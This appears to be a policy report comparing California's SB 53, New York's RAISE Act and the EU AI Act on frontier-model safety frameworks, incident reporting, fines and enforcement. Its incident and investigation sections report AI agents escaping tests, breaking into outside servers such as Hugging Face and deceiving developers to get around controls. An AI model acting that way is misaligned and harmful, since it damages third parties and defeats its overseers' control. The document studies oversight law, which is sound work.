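The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in more detail how its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, will meet those duties. Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act.

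*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than those of any American state. The EU's Code includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which company frameworks mostly leave out. It also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

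| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
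| What companies publish | Framework, reasons for material changes, a report on each new model | Same | Framework, possibly shortened or redacted |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sets the substance | The company | The company, though the state office can add reporting rules | The company, within the Code's measures |
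| Who checks | A state office reads reports; the attorney general can sue | The new office reads reports; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which can test models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Thresholds stay with the companies

None of these laws sets a common danger threshold, and each company can still change its own. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but California gives no official the power to reject the change. Under SB 53, Google could still have rewritten its cyberattack threshold much as it did in 2025, but it would have had to publish a justification.

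The computing limit may also leave out many of the models that matter. As of May 2026, CSIS reports, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest duties covered about six times as many models as SB 53 did. These outside estimates are uncertain, however. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, even though none of its models was among the three.

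#### Whether the law rewards vagueness

Critics say that requiring a company by law to follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will block 99% of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and another promises "appropriate" filters. If the first developer's filters block 97%, it has broken its framework and may owe a fine. If the second developer's filters block only 80%, the attorney general would still have to prove that 80% was inappropriate, so the first developer runs the greater legal risk even though its filters block more requests.

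Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. The company endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. By her account, the new document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the compliance framework, because it wrote the framework to be easy to meet.

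One reasonable defence of keeping two documents is that if every ambitious goal became a legal duty, a company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious goals, and the public would lose the more useful document. SB 53 also reaches further than Gallagher's account suggests. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic could be liable for falsely saying it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. But the ban does not stop the company from openly dropping a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy.

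New York may be able to reduce the problem. Its new office can ask companies for more information in the interests of safety and transparency, so it could perhaps require them to state measurable thresholds, but it has no clear power to set those thresholds itself.

#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that critics believe the company's framework required. As of December 2026, the complaint does not appear to have led to a public enforcement action. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and SB 53 does not require that office to answer a complaint or explain a decision not to sue.

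A lawsuit would also face practical difficulties. GPT-5.3-Codex is not among the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations, so the state might first have to establish how much computing OpenAI had used, including for the underlying model. The court would then have to interpret a framework that OpenAI itself calls ambiguous, and if the wording really was unclear, the state would struggle to prove that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The law's good-faith exception would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework.

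### What the fines are worth

Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, in about 26 minutes, and the $3 million that New York allows for a repeat violation in about 79 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about eleven days of revenue.

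Anthropic has probably grown since then. If its revenue has doubled to $40 billion a year, the California fine equals 13 minutes of revenue and the EU maximum is $1.2 billion. A fixed fine becomes smaller relative to revenue as a company grows, unlike a fine set as a percentage of sales. However, the EU calculates its fine from actual yearly sales, which for a fast-growing company are lower than its latest revenue rate.

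In the two-company game, deterring an early release took a fine above $400 million, which is 400 times the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one violation. The EU could impose such a fine, but only if the Commission used more than two-thirds of its $600 million maximum. California could collect more than $1 million by finding several violations, though SB 53 has no rule for counting them. Even the maximum fine for ten violations, $10 million, would be less than four and a half hours of the company's revenue.

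California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in the final amendments, according to an analysis for the Legislature. State Assembly analysts had described an earlier draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030, and legislators dropped that requirement too.

Besides fining a developer that breaks the AI Act, the EU can restrict the sale of its model or order the developer to withdraw it, which for a popular product might hurt more than the fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, quoted in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), considers this power one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a company could say it had already shut the model down and moved to another one.

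### What governments learn

The laws do most to address outsiders' lack of information about developers. Before SB 53, a developer in California could change its own safety rules without explaining why, and it could tell the state nothing about internal deployment.

But the states define a reportable incident narrowly. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test, breaks into another company's servers and causes $50 million in damage, but injures nobody. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Its definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has a shorter deadline but uses the same definition. The EU's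 Code calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

According to the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed the state's definition so that certain kinds of incident count only if they actually cause harm. Companies might therefore not have had to report many of the incidents of summer 2026 to the state, even though those incidents changed how they tested their models. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

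The EU's broader rule has not removed that discretion either. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's later attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

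Much of what officials learn stays secret. California and New York keep incident reports and internal-risk summaries out of public records and publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the complete versions for five years, but SB 53 doesn't give officials a routine right to read them. California also lets a company choose its own reasonable schedule for the internal-risk summaries, while New York's office must agree to any schedule other than the usual every three months.

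California's SB 53 gives safety staff some protection if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The RAISE Act has no such protection. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who gave the same information to METR, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, might not be protected.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, since it can obtain access to a model and run its own tests. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, so the unit had little more than one person per provider.

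### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The main federal inquiry in the United States relies on a law much older than any AI safety framework. By 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

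Deception law could make some voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be misleading its customers. But like SB 53, it has the weakness that a company can avoid making false promises by keeping its promises vague.

The European Commission is closer to testing a law written for AI. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information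 and was still assessing the replies, so it had not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that officials "won't enforce in the testing phase" but can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which they say happened at Hugging Face.

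The Commission had told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risk applies throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce during testing. If officials can act only after an escape has harmed someone in Europe, a company could neglect the duty for months without consequence. If Scannell is right, officials might not be able to act even then. Either reading leaves a gap in enforcement during internal deployment, where companies first use their most capable models.

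Private plaintiffs also have to rely on other law. The RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, although employees can sue over retaliation. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the Hugging Face attack violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. A ruling against the company could make careless testing more expensive.

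### The case against binding rules

Opponents of regulation worry mainly that a law will lock in poor tests, burden small firms, or push development abroad. They are partly right about the first, since SB 53's computing threshold can become outdated even though the law prescribes no tests. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. The EU can move faster because its AI Office can designate a model as dangerous even if it falls below the usual threshold.

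The burden on small firms depends on the law. State laws exempt smaller companies from most duties, whereas the EU's rules depend mainly on the computing power used to train a model, so a start-up with little income could face the strictest ones. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But a law that covers small, dangerous models will burden more small companies.

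Moving abroad would not help a developer much in avoiding these laws if it still wanted to sell its models in the same places. EU rules apply to models on the EU market, and the RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate in New York. A company could instead delay a release in Europe, which would hurt European customers more than it would hurt a developer in California.

Poor drafting is another risk. When Hochul signed the original RAISE bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version follows California's law more closely, which made it easier to comply with but also made it rely, as California's does, on rules that companies write themselves.

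CSIS finds that, in general, bills that copied industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. Industry opposition helped remove mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills, although Illinois kept it. Legislators thus based these laws on company frameworks partly because that was what they could pass, which is weak evidence that frameworks are the best basis.

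### The contest over federal law

The single federal statute that Londono favours would override these state laws, perhaps without replacing the duties they impose. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considered onerous.

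The White House sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026. Gallagher notes that they called for overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress passed a law on these lines, American developers would no longer have a legal duty to follow a framework. They would answer mainly to the FTC, the courts and, for models sold in Europe, the European Commission.

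Congress has not agreed on a stricter alternative. Opponents blocked a bill for mandatory reviews of frontier models on 29 September 2026, the same day that six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. But the administration has shown it is willing to restrict AI by other means. In June it used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls can stop a company much faster than SB 53 can, but officials can impose them without first publishing a safety standard for companies to meet.

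A federal law need not be weaker than the state laws. CSIS finds that American and European rules both already require companies to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Congress could adopt these four basic duties as a minimum and let states go further, or it could override the state laws with a federal law that requires audits and sets larger fines. California and New York each already allow a state office to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.
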